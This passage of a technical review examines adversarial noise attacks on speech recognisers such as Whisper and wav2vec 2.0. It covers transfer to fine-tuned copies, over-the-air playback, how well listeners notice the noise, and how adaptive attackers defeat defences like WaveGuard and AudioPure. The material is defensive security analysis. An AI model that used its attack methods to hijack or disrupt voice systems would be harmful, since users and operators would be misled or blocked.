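| Public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Own defended copy, trained on other speech | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Own defended copy, trained on the target's speech with another seed | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
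| The target itself (white-box) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

An attacker who trained a defended copy on public audiobook recordings could roughly double the error rate for Whisper medium. Having the target's own training data added only about 4 or 5 points. The defence therefore forces an attacker to do extra work, but that work removes much of the protection.

Against this better-informed attacker, TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training almost disappears. Across three models in Polish and Portuguese, the average error rate was 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with standard adversarial training. The team did not repeat the training runs, so the 1.9-point gap could be chance. In the white-box test, the two defences were within 0.6 points of each other.

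Testing a defence only against noise from the public model can be misleading. Training the Polish copy of Whisper only on noise from that model gave an error rate of 22.4% against the same kind of noise, lower than the full defence's 24.2%. Against noise from another defended copy, however, the simpler method's error rate was 57.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full defence.

Abdullah and colleagues found no transfer between DeepSpeech copies trained from scratch with different seeds. Here, on copies trained with another seed, the noise lost only 8 to 9 points compared with a white-box attack. Two differences help to explain the contrast. These copies began with the same public weights, and the noise only had to cause errors, not produce a chosen phrase.

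### Which kinds of transfer are established

| Relationship between surrogate and target | Any wrong transcript | A chosen, unrelated transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Target is a fine-tuned copy of a public model | Strong for all four models tested in 2026 | Partial between wav2vec copies in 2022 |
| Same design, separately trained from scratch | Little direct evidence | None between DeepSpeech copies in 2020 |
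| Different self-supervised models | Very strong in 2022 | Partial, best with two surrogates |
| Self-supervised surrogates, targets without such pretraining | Strong for the four models tested in 2022 | Almost none |
| Commercial service of unknown design | Poorly documented | A few successes reported by 2021 |

The evidence of transfer to fine-tuned copies is the strongest because it covers several architectures and languages and larger amounts of training data. It is also the most relevant to organisations that adapt Whisper and assume that private weights will protect them. However, the public models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. The attacker also had each complete recording, computed separate noise for it, and added the noise directly to the file.

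The evidence on commercial services is thin and old. The services that Chen and colleagues attacked have had years to change their models. Companies also rarely disclose whether their recognisers started from public ones, so an outsider can't tell whether a service should be as vulnerable as the hospital's copy of Whisper or as resistant to outputting an attacker's chosen phrase as a model trained from scratch.

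## Tests through loudspeakers and with human listeners

Someone who wants to disrupt recognition of live speech has to play the noise through a loudspeaker instead of editing a file. The room alters the noise on its way to the microphone, and people nearby may hear it too.

### What a room does to computed noise

Suppose a user is talking in a kitchen while a loudspeaker on the far counter plays computed noise. The microphone records

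$$r = h_s * s + h_\delta * \delta + b$$

where $s$ is the speech, $\delta$ the noise and $b$ the background sound. Each $h$ is a room impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if that source made one very short click. It contains the click, weakened by distance, and then the echoes from walls and furniture. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones:

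$$(h*\delta)(n)=\sum_{k\ge 0} h(k)\,\delta(n-k)$$

An echo that arrives 5 milliseconds late, for example, adds a weaker copy of the noise shifted by 80 samples.

Computed noise works because thousands of tiny changes all push the loss in the same direction. Echo mixes each change with earlier ones, so many of them push the wrong way and the total effect shrinks. Loudspeakers and microphones also weaken or remove the parts of the noise at very low and very high frequencies.

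Timing is another difficulty. At 2,000 hertz, sound travels about 9 centimetres in half a cycle (0.25 milliseconds). If the user leans that much closer to the microphone, noise that used to strengthen the voice at that frequency may weaken it instead. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that shifts of less than a millisecond can ruin an attack, and that researchers have tested most attacks only on audio files.

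Many loudspeaker tests mix the speech and the noise in advance and play both from one loudspeaker. This keeps them aligned in time, which an attacker can't do when a person is speaking live. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) describes a test with separate loudspeakers, but it took place in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes.

Echo alone also causes errors. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, the word error rate for clean speech was 15.4% in simulated rooms and 4.5% without the simulation. A loudspeaker test therefore needs a control in which the same speech is played in the same room without the adversarial noise. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) included such a control and reported an error rate of 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% under attack.

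### Averaging over simulated rooms

An attacker rarely knows the exact impulse response of the room. Researchers therefore compute noise that works on average over many simulated rooms. For an untargeted attack, the objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[L(h*(x+\delta),\ y)\big]\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over rooms. Each room has its own gradient, and averaging cancels the parts that help in only a few rooms. The remaining noise is sturdier but less efficient in any particular room. If its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with one room's gradient, it needs twice the amplitude, or 6 decibels more, to have the same effect there as noise made for that room.

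In the 2019 study with simulated rooms, noise computed without room simulation never produced the chosen transcript in the test rooms, while noise averaged over rooms did so 63% of the time. Every listener who heard the averaged version reported noise. Shaping the averaged noise with a model of hearing made it only somewhat less noticeable and lowered the success rate to about 50%.

Adversarial noise made with room simulation is usually louder than noise meant to be fed in as a file, but it can be quieter than noise that works over the air without simulation. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid short phrases in music and played it half a metre from a microphone. Without simulated echo, the attack on a cello recording worked only when the noise was 4.2 decibels stronger than the music. With simulated echo, it worked with noise 9.3 decibels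 weaker than the music.

Yakura and Sakuma played hundreds of versions of each signal and selected ones that had worked in all ten plays, so their reported 100% success rate applies only to the selected versions. A new signal in a new room would probably do worse.

### The wav2vec test of 2026

One would expect an attack to become less effective as its noise becomes harder to hear. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found the opposite. He played altered recordings through a small portable loudspeaker, recorded them with a laptop and counted how often wav2vec 2.0 returned exactly the chosen text. In some versions, he penalised any noise above the ear's masking threshold. He also left out parts of the simulation in turn:

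| Simulated while computing the noise | Successes in 10 plays, no masking penalty | Successes in 10 plays, with penalty | Error rate against the chosen text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, room and timing shifts | 0 | 4 | 9% |
| Room and timing shifts only | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Devices and room only | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| Devices and timing shifts only | 0 | 0 | 87% |

Protopopov calls the benefit of masking unexpected and doesn't explain it. A longer search is a likely reason, since it may have made the noise more robust regardless of masking. His program raised the masking penalty only after the noise had succeeded in every simulated room, then kept searching. With the full simulation, computing the noise took 11.5 hours with the penalty and one hour without it. Giving both versions the same computing time would test this explanation.

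Room simulation was essential but not enough. The noise worked in several hundred simulated rooms, but when Protopopov played it in a real one, it worked at most four times in ten. Each row covers ten plays of a single recording, so the success counts are rough.

Masking made the noise less obvious, but Protopopov says it still sounded like noise, and he did not run a listening test. He measured errors only against the text the attacker wanted the recognizer to output. A playback that failed to produce that text may still have kept the recognizer from transcribing the original words correctly, so his results don't show how well the attack would work if the goal were only to disrupt transcription.

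### Noise for live speech

None of those signals would work on a sentence the attacker has not heard. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) therefore trained a network to generate noise for upcoming speech from the previous two seconds of audio. When added to audio files, the noise raised DeepSpeech's word error rate from 11.3% to 80.2%. White noise with the same amplitude limit raised it only to 12.8%, and white noise 22 decibels stronger raised it to 47.1%. The network's noise had a much smaller effect on wav2vec 2.0, which it had not trained against, raising the error rate from 3.8% to 28.0%.

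Chiquier and colleagues compare their adversarial noise to the sound of a quiet air conditioner and report that it also worked in real rooms. They point out that the noise has to carry as far as the voice, since the attacker may not know where the microphone is.

The *GhostPrefix* attack by Liu and colleagues plays a sound of about one to three seconds before the speech, so it doesn't need to cover or match unknown words. They shaped the sound to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. In an encoder-decoder model, a sound that controls the beginning of the transcript can also affect the rest.

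Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of targeted attack through a loudspeaker. One put chosen words in front of an otherwise accurate transcript, and the other replaced the whole transcript. These are the success rates for the smaller Whisper model they used and for a version of Omnilingual, Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages:

| Place | Average ambient level | Words added, Whisper base | Words added, Omnilingual | Transcript replaced, Omnilingual |
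|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Studio apartment with a loud air conditioner | 60 dB | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Parked car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Parked car, engine idling | 50 dB | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Car at 40–50 miles per hour | 66 dB | 83% | 77% | 73% |

Here the decibels are sound levels measured at the laptop, not signal-to-noise ratios. The attack weakened noticeably only in the moving car.

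#### How favourable the conditions were

Indoors, the attacker's loudspeaker was 20 centimetres from the laptop in attacks that added words and 10 centimetres away in attacks that replaced the transcript. Moving it from 10 centimetres to 2 metres would weaken the direct sound by 26 decibels. An attacker could turn up the volume to compensate, but people would then be more likely to notice. These results show that the signal still works after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone with background noise, but not that it works from across a room.

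The tests also used few speech recordings, two indoors and one in the car, with ten plays for each combination of signal and recording. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on five people in spontaneous conversation and report high success for all of them, though only with Whisper base.

The researchers describe the attack as synchronisation-free. It doesn't need the precise alignment that noise mixed into speech does, but in the live tests they played the sound as the person started to speak or during a natural pause. It might be less effective if played in the middle of a word.

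The version meant only to disrupt recognition was never played through a loudspeaker. In tests on audio files, it raised the average word error rate of eight models to 118%. The six Whisper models all had rates between 99.7% and 103.4%. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%, so Whisper may often have returned little or no text.

In one demonstration, a voice assistant built on Whisper picked up the added words, while Zoom's transcription service, running in the same room, transcribed only the user's question. The simpler explanation for this difference is that the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. Liu and colleagues instead take it as confirmation that people would not hear the words, although Zoom's recogniser is not a human listener.

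### Distance and obstacles

*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) tested noise against Kaldi, an older recogniser, at distances from 1 to 6 metres and in several real rooms. A signal counted as successful only if Kaldi returned exactly the chosen text in at least one of five plays. In the most successful test, 5 of 20 signals succeeded.

Errors relative to the chosen text generally increased with distance, but the increase slowed after about 2 metres, and for one type of signal the errors then fell. This may be because the room's echo barely weakens with distance.

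Blocking the direct path made the attack less reliable:

| Room | Signals that worked with a clear path | Signals that worked with the path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

In the office, the blocked loudspeaker stood outside an open door, so one signal worked from another room. The counts are too small to rank the rooms. They also measure disruption poorly, because a transcript with one wrong word in the chosen sentence counted as a failure even if none of the original speech remained.

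Schönherr and colleagues conclude that noise made for rooms in general works better than noise fitted to the test room, and their average error rates support this. But across speech, music and birdsong, six of 60 signals of each type worked, so the two types did equally well by their own definition of success.

Here too, making the noise more robust made it louder. Simulating longer echoes increased the number of signals that worked in the most echoing laboratory setting from zero to two, but lowered the segmental signal-to-noise ratio from 7.6 to 3.2 decibels.

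Newer tests do not necessarily cover a wider range of conditions. The speaker-recognition recordings in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) were all made in a soundproof studio, with the microphone at one angle and 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) varied the distance and angle of a second voice and found that greater distance generally weakened the received signal.

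### What listeners notice

Calling noise "imperceptible" can mean that people can't hear it even when they compare recordings carefully, that they could hear it but don't notice it while busy talking, or that they notice it but take it for ordinary noise. The last may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt recognition, because a hiss in a café gives nobody a reason to suspect an attack.

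#### How the question changes the answer

The 2019 study with simulated rooms asked online listeners with headphones three questions about similar recordings:

| Question | No computed noise | Noise made for files | Noise made for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you hear any noise? (yes) | 19% and 6% in separate tests | 23% | 83% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% by guessing | 66% | 89% |
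| Are these two identical? (no) | 15% | 24% | 71% |

Listeners who heard a recording by itself had trouble telling whether it contained the adversarial noise made for audio files, but many detected the noise when they could compare the recording with the original.

Listeners reported noise in 19% of clean recordings when the alterations to the other recordings were subtle, but in only 6% when the altered recordings were obviously noisy. The researchers suggest that hearing obvious noise made the clean recordings seem cleaner.

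The strongest evidence that adversarial noise can be inaudible comes from *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025). Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment tried to tell attacked recordings from clean ones, and on average they did not do significantly better than chance. Using expert listeners made the test demanding, but it had only 12 pairs of recordings, and some participants did much better than others. The noise also targeted programs that remove noise from speech, not recognisers, and listeners heard the files directly. Noise that must still work after being played aloud in a room would probably be easier to hear.

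#### Heard as ordinary noise

Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 online listeners about each of their altered music clips. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Some compared the sound to a poor phone connection or birds in the background. Even when given a list of eight possible phrases, at most 8% chose the right one, and most said they were not sure.

That is good evidence that people take such a signal for noise. It does not support Yakura and Sakuma's description of the signals as "almost unnoticeable", because for every clip, at least 32% of listeners noticed something, and for one clip more than half did.

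The *GhostPrefix* listening study had 20 participants, who also used headphones in a quiet place. Liu and colleagues told them that all the clips were everyday sounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, average naturalness ratings were 4.1 for real sounds and between 2.4 and 2.9 for attack sounds. Average ratings of how unusual the clips seemed were 1.7 for real sounds and between 2.8 and 3.4 for attack sounds. Participants clearly heard a difference without being told to expect one. They might still ignore a strange notification tone in an office, but the study did not test that.

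The ratings also show that a higher signal-to-noise ratio did not always make a sound seem more natural. The sound made for Whisper large-v3-turbo was the closest to the everyday sound it imitated, with a ratio of 25.1 decibels, yet it received the lowest naturalness score. The sound made for Whisper base received the highest score, although its ratio was only 12.6 decibels.

Some studies measure only which sound listeners find more pleasant. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), 20 listeners preferred music computed for the attack to white noise of equal energy. Most people would prefer almost any music to white noise, so this does not show that the music would go unnoticed. When played aloud, the music produced the intended translation in 31 to 38 of 60 attempts, depending on the language.

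#### Noticing a second voice

A voice is harder to pass off as noise. For *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), researchers added speech to videos at different volumes and asked 16 people whether a voice seemed to have been added. In a separate test, the added voice named a wrong answer to a question about the video, and the researchers counted how often Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave that answer:

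| Volume of the added voice | People who reported an added voice | Model gave the wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Muted | not reported | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| 0.1 | 34.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 54.7% |

The voice changed few of the model's answers when it was too quiet for most people to notice, and everybody heard it when it was loud enough to have a large effect. Some of the 22.7% may be false alarms, like the noise that other listeners reported in clean recordings.

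All of these listeners were paying attention to the sound, not holding a conversation, cooking or driving, so the studies provide little evidence of how often people would overlook the same noise in daily life. People would probably miss more of it, but they might notice a loudspeaker 10 centimetres from their laptop.

### Real products and real incidents

Real products have also failed in such tests. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, designed guitar-like music to stop an Amazon Echo from recognising its wake word, "Alexa". They computed it using their own imitation of Amazon's detector, then played it to the real device. The Echo's F1 score, which is 100% when a detector has no missed wake words or false alarms, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. Ordinary music at the same volume lowered the score less.

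The Echo test is old, and the wake-word detector is a much smaller model than a full recogniser. When Li and colleagues tried several earlier attacks on transcription, Alexa and Siri still transcribed the speech correctly. The Echo result shows that a commercial product can fail in a real room, but not that today's transcription services would.

The evidence here comes from experiments, not from reported attacks on users. A real attack could easily go unreported because it would look like an ordinary recognition error. The user would see a garbled transcript, or a voice agent would ask for an address again, as it might on a bad phone line. If the operator kept only the transcript, nobody could later tell what had caused the error. Even in a saved recording, the attack might sound like a faint hiss or a notification tone.

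## Tests of defences against computed noise

Developers can defend a recogniser against computed noise by retraining the model, cleaning the audio before recognition, or detecting signs of an attack and asking the user to repeat themselves. Researchers have reported large gains from all three, but many of these gains shrink or vanish once the attacker knows about the defence, so a score is of little use unless readers know what the attacker knew.

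### What an adaptive attack changes

Suppose an operator puts a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of Whisper. An attacker who doesn't know about the filter computes noise against Whisper alone. The filter removes part of that noise, and the attack weakens. An adaptive attacker treats the filter $g$ and the recogniser $f$ as a single model and computes noise against both:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\ y\big)\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

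The search then moves the noise to frequencies that the filter lets through.

Results can differ greatly depending on whether the attacker knows about the defence. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, a low-pass filter cut Whisper-small's word error rate under a standard gradient attack from 61.1% to 16.3%, but the attacker had not accounted for the filter. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a low-pass filter and four similar treatments on a recogniser of ten spoken digits, against an attacker who knew about them. With every treatment, the recogniser got at least 99% of clean digits right but only 1% of attacked ones, the same as with no defence. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

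A failed adaptive attack can also mislead, because a gradient search may stall for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports that one noise-removal program resisted attack better than three others, but its gradients often grew to $10^{30}$ or more, which made the calculation unstable. Another kind of search might avoid that problem. A useful check is to keep raising the limit on the noise's loudness. If the defence withstands even very loud noise, the search is probably at fault.

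### Training with ordinary noise

The cheapest defence is one that many developers already use. During training, software adds recorded sounds and echo to clean speech while keeping the correct transcript as the goal. The model learns weights $\theta$ that lower the average loss over many sounds $n$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(f_\theta(x+n),\ y)\big]$$

Learning to ignore many harmless sounds helps a model against an attack only if the model also becomes less sensitive to the most harmful sound.

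Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested the idea on four designs: a wav2vec 2.0 model, two encoder-decoder models and a transformer. They trained each design on unaltered audiobooks, then on audiobooks at slightly varied speeds, and finally with varied speeds, background noise and echo together. With full access to each model, they computed noise for 300 recordings to produce chosen sentences. The table compares the first and last kinds of training:

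| Design | Error rate in ordinary noise | Attacks that succeeded | Extra loudness the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 0.0 dB |
| Encoder-decoder 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 3.3 dB |
| Encoder-decoder 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 4.3 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 1.4 dB |

Noise training helped most against attacks in the two designs where it had also helped most against ordinary noise. But a difference of 4.3 decibels is only a factor of about 1.6 in amplitude, and most attacks still succeeded. Even an attack that failed to produce the chosen sentence may have garbled the original words.

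One result, for wav2vec 2.0, doesn't fit the explanation. Training on speech at varied speeds alone forced the attacker to use noise 5.8 decibels louder, but adding background noise and echo to the training removed that gain. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may help in general, whether or not the variety comes from noise. Chance differences between training runs could also produce this pattern.

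These are small models from 2024 or earlier, but training on far more varied audio has not solved the problem either. In the 2026 tests, Whisper-small had error rates between 40% and 99.5% with no other defence, despite Whisper's huge training set.

#### Why the best model in noise can be worse under attack

Speech Robust Bench found that the models with the fewest errors in everyday noise were not always the most robust against computed noise. Pizzi and colleagues appeared to find the opposite, but they kept the model design fixed and changed the training, while the benchmark compared finished models with different designs, sizes and training data.

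The noise-trained wav2vec 2.0 model made less than half as many errors in ordinary noise as the first encoder-decoder model, yet every attack on it succeeded, while a quarter of the attacks on the encoder-decoder model failed. Without any noise training, the most and least sensitive designs differed by 29 decibels in how much noise an attack needed. Noise training changed that amount by at most 4.3 decibels for any one design, so differences in design can easily outweigh its benefit.

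There is also reason to expect only a modest benefit, because noise training lowers the average error over recorded sounds, while an attacker searches for the single worst signal. Coping with a loud fan also depends on guessing covered words from context, which does not make the model less sensitive to a faint signal that covers no words.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims at the worst case directly by replacing the average over sounds with a maximum:

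$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\ y)\Big]$$

The maximum stands for the noise that software recomputes against the model at every training step. The defence relies on real attacks staying within a limit like the one used in training.

Wu and colleagues tested digit recognisers against an attacker with full access. An adversarially trained recogniser was 71% accurate under attack, compared with 1% for an ordinary one. Both the attack and the training capped the largest sample of the noise. When the attacker capped the noise's $L_2$ norm instead, the adversarially trained recogniser's accuracy fell to 65%, even though both limits allow the same maximum total energy.

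Choosing among ten digits is much easier than transcribing open speech. Nafez and colleagues' adversarially trained recognisers still had an average word error rate of 45%, too high for most purposes, when the attacker had a similar defended copy.

### Comparing transcripts of altered copies

*WaveGuard*, a detector from 2021, doesn't need the access to the model's weights or the large amount of computing that retraining does. It transcribes the recording and an altered copy, then measures the character error rate between the two transcripts. If the rate exceeds a threshold, it flags the recording. The assumption is that small alterations barely change the transcript of ordinary speech but destroy the details that computed noise depends on.

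The simpler alterations filter the recording, round its samples to fewer levels, or lower the sampling rate and raise it again. Others rebuild the sound from a compact description. One method keeps only the energy in a set of frequency bands, as in Whisper's spectrum, and estimates a new waveform from it. Another, linear predictive coding, describes the changing shape of the vocal tract and generates speech from that description. Noise can survive rebuilding only if it changes the features that the description keeps.

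When attackers were unaware of the detector, its accuracy on noise aimed at a chosen sentence was 95–100% with every alteration. Accuracy was only 83–92% on universal noise, which is meant to cause any error. When an alteration disrupts a targeted attack, the whole transcript usually changes, but universal noise leaves a garbled version of the original words, and the altered copy's transcript may be garbled in much the same way.

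The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The noise now had to produce the chosen sentence from both the recording and its altered copy:

| Alteration | Detection accuracy, unaware attacker | Detection accuracy, adaptive attacker | Adaptive noise, peak measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −33 dB |
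| Rebuilding from frequency bands | 100% | 95.5% | −29 dB |
| The same, louder attack | 100% | 84% | −24 dB |
| The same, loudest attack | 100% | 50% | −15 dB |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Without any detector, the attack needed noise at −45 decibels, so filtering forced the attacker to raise the noise by about one decibel. Rebuilding the speech forced a 30-decibel increase, which made the noise plainly audible. Linear predictive coding did slightly worse, failing at −17 decibels.

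The 30-decibel result is the most encouraging for any defence that needs little computation, but the adaptive attack always aimed to produce a chosen sentence. An attacker who only wants to disrupt recognition has more freedom, because any wrong transcription will do if it persists after the defence alters the audio. *WaveGuard* did not test that kind of attack, and it tested the adaptive attack only on DeepSpeech.

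Partial testing can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. One older detector compared the transcript of a recording's opening with the start of the full transcript. Its designers tested it against attackers who knew part of the method, but *WaveGuard* reports that a later attack that took the whole method into account fooled it every time.

Detection also helps less against disruption than against hidden commands. An agent that detects noise in a spoken address and asks the customer to repeat it avoids a wrong delivery, but an attacker who keeps playing the noise can still prevent the customer from ordering.

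### Purification with a diffusion model

Wu and colleagues' own defence, AudioPure, tries to recover the speech. It first adds a little random noise to the incoming recording to drown the computed pattern:

$$x' = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_{\text{attacked}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$$

Here $z$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha$, a number just below 1, sets how much of it to mix in. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise gradually into realistic audio, then removes noise in several small steps and passes the result to the recogniser.

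The random noise has to be strong enough to mask the computed noise but weak enough to keep the speech recognisable. Against faint computed noise, the digit recogniser's accuracy was 94% with one step and 67% with ten. Against computed noise with eight times the amplitude, its accuracy was 0% with one step and 69% with five. An operator has to choose the number of steps without knowing how loud an attack will be.

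Wu and colleagues let the attacker calculate gradients through the whole purification process. Since the attacker can't predict which noise the defence will add, they also tried averaging over many random draws of that noise, but this barely helped the attack.

| Digit recogniser | Clean audio | Full-access attack, largest sample limited | Full-access attack, $L_2$ norm limited | Attack that only submits audio |
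|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

AudioPure did equally well under both limits because its designers did not train it on any particular kind of attack. Adversarial training did better against the attacker without access to the weights. A version of AudioPure that cleaned the spectrum instead of the waveform reached only 49% under the $L_2$ limit, so purification works better on some representations of sound than on others.

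A purifier for digits only has to restore enough of the sound to tell ten words apart. Diffusion has looked much weaker on full sentences. In Nafez and colleagues' Polish test, for example, the error rate under attack stayed above 50%.

### Randomised smoothing

None of the results so far rules out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. It makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the recogniser on all of them and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly, no added signal with an $L_2$ norm below a certain radius can change the result. In its simplest form, the radius is

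$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise, $p$ is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution. The share must be above one half. At 95%, the radius is $1.64\sigma$.

Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with their purifier, AudioPure. For 40% of the digits, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change under any added noise with a norm up to 0.25. At a norm of 1.5, this fell to 13%. Smoothing used random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times the RMS of the speech in this report's earlier examples, and accuracy was only about 45% even with no attack. In their ordinary tests, AudioPure used far less random noise and kept 84% accuracy against real attacks with a norm of 0.253.

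#### What the guarantee covers in a sentence

The theorem applies to a single answer, such as one digit. The simplest way to apply it to a transcript is to treat the whole text as one answer, so that two transcripts count as the same only if every word matches. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and each comes out right in 95% of the noisy copies, independently of the others. The full text is right in $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the copies, and the radius shrinks from $1.64\sigma$ for a single word to $0.25\sigma$. With 20 words, the share falls to 36%, and there is no guarantee.

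The remaining radius is very small. If the random noise is 20 decibels weaker than the speech, the guarantee for the ten-word sentence covers only computed noise at least 80 decibels weaker than the speech. Most of the attacks in this report used louder noise, 20 to 40 decibels weaker than the speech.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), by Olivier and Raj, adapts smoothing to transcripts, partly by using ROVER, which aligns several transcripts and votes on each word. Voting can produce a good transcript even if no two of the originals agree completely. But the guarantee for a single answer does not simply carry over to each word, because one inserted word shifts all the later ones and the alignment itself depends on the noise. A developer could instead seek a guarantee for a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the transcript contains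 "off".

Even a full guarantee from smoothing means only that the recogniser's answer stays the same under changes that are small when measured sample by sample. If the recogniser transcribes the clean sentence incorrectly, the guarantee applies to that incorrect answer. An attack can also change a recording in ways the guarantee does not cover.

### An attack that rebuilds the speech

Adversarial training and smoothing both treat an attack as a small signal added to the waveform. In June 2026, the researchers behind *Beyond Waveform Robustness* showed how much that leaves out. Their attack uses a network $E$ that converts speech into features describing its sounds, and a vocoder $V$, a program that generates audio from such features. It changes the features slightly and generates the sentence anew:

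$$x_{\text{attacked}} = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big)$$

The search for $\delta$ raises Whisper-small's loss on the correct transcript. It also penalises abrupt changes in features and excess high-frequency sound, so that the result still resembles natural speech.

The researchers compared the new attack with five earlier ones on English audiobooks. These are Whisper-small's word error rates under the new attack and three of the earlier ones. The second gradient attack is a variant designed to transfer between models.

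| Defence | No attack | Gradient steps | Gradient steps, transfer variant | *Muting Whisper* | Rebuilt speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Four kinds of adversarial training | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 5.9–6.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| *WaveGuard* | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
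| Voting | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

*WaveGuard* is a detector, so its error rates here presumably come from transcribing the altered copy.

The attack from *Muting Whisper* was the most damaging without a defence, but almost harmless under every defence except voting. The researchers computed all the attacks on the undefended Whisper-small, so the 6% under adversarial training shows only that a sound made for the original model no longer works on a retrained one. An attacker who computed a new sound against the retrained model might do much better.

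The rebuilt speech also came from the undefended model, by a method that took no account of the defences, yet it still caused error rates near 70% under most of them. A high error rate under a non-adaptive attack is strong evidence that a defence fails, but a low one is only weak evidence that it works.

#### Is it still a fair comparison?

The researchers tested whether generating speech anew was enough to confuse the recogniser. When they removed the part of the search that raises the loss, the recogniser's error rate was 6.6%, close to its rate on clean speech. Ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked recordings got 5.5% of the words wrong. In 86% of pairs, they judged the attacked recording indistinguishable from the original, though a panel of ten is small.

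The researchers discarded attack settings that scored below a minimum on three automatic measures of speech quality, then used the most damaging setting that remained. They did not hold the attacks to a common loudness limit. A rebuilt waveform can differ from the original in almost every sample and still sound the same, so it probably falls far outside the range of changes that adversarial training prepares a model for. The training may work as designed and still not protect against changes that people hardly hear.

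The advantage over earlier attacks also varied. Under *WaveGuard*, the rebuilt speech did only 1.6 points more damage than the transfer variant of the gradient attack. The voting defence barely affected either attack.

A second set of tests, in Mandarin, gave similar error rates of 65% to 75% for the rebuilt speech. Some of the other figures look wrong. With AudioPure, the character error rate was 27.7% on clean speech but 6.0% under *Muting Whisper*. An attack should not make a transcript more accurate, so the Mandarin results for AudioPure deserve little weight.

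#### Transfer and playback

The rebuilt speech also raised the error rates of models that the attacker had not used, to 53% for an undefended Whisper-large, 40% for a HuBERT model and 42% for a wav2vec 2.0 model. The last two are CTC models with different encoders from Whisper's. HuBERT's error rate stayed above 30% under every defence, and a low-pass filter increased wav2vec 2.0's to 48%. The researchers did not test commercial services or recognisers that transcribe speech as it arrives.

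The playback test mentioned earlier, in which the error rate rose from 7.45% to 78.23%, used 100 sentences from three speakers. A loudspeaker played each sentence at a fixed volume indoors, and smartphones facing it recorded the sound. The paper calls this an initial test, and the room, distance and background noise were not varied.

The loudspeaker played the entire altered sentence, with nobody speaking live. An attacker needs a finished recording and about ten seconds of computing per sentence, and must then replace the original with the altered version. That could work on a voice message or a recorded broadcast, but not on someone talking to a device, because the microphone would still pick up the real voice.

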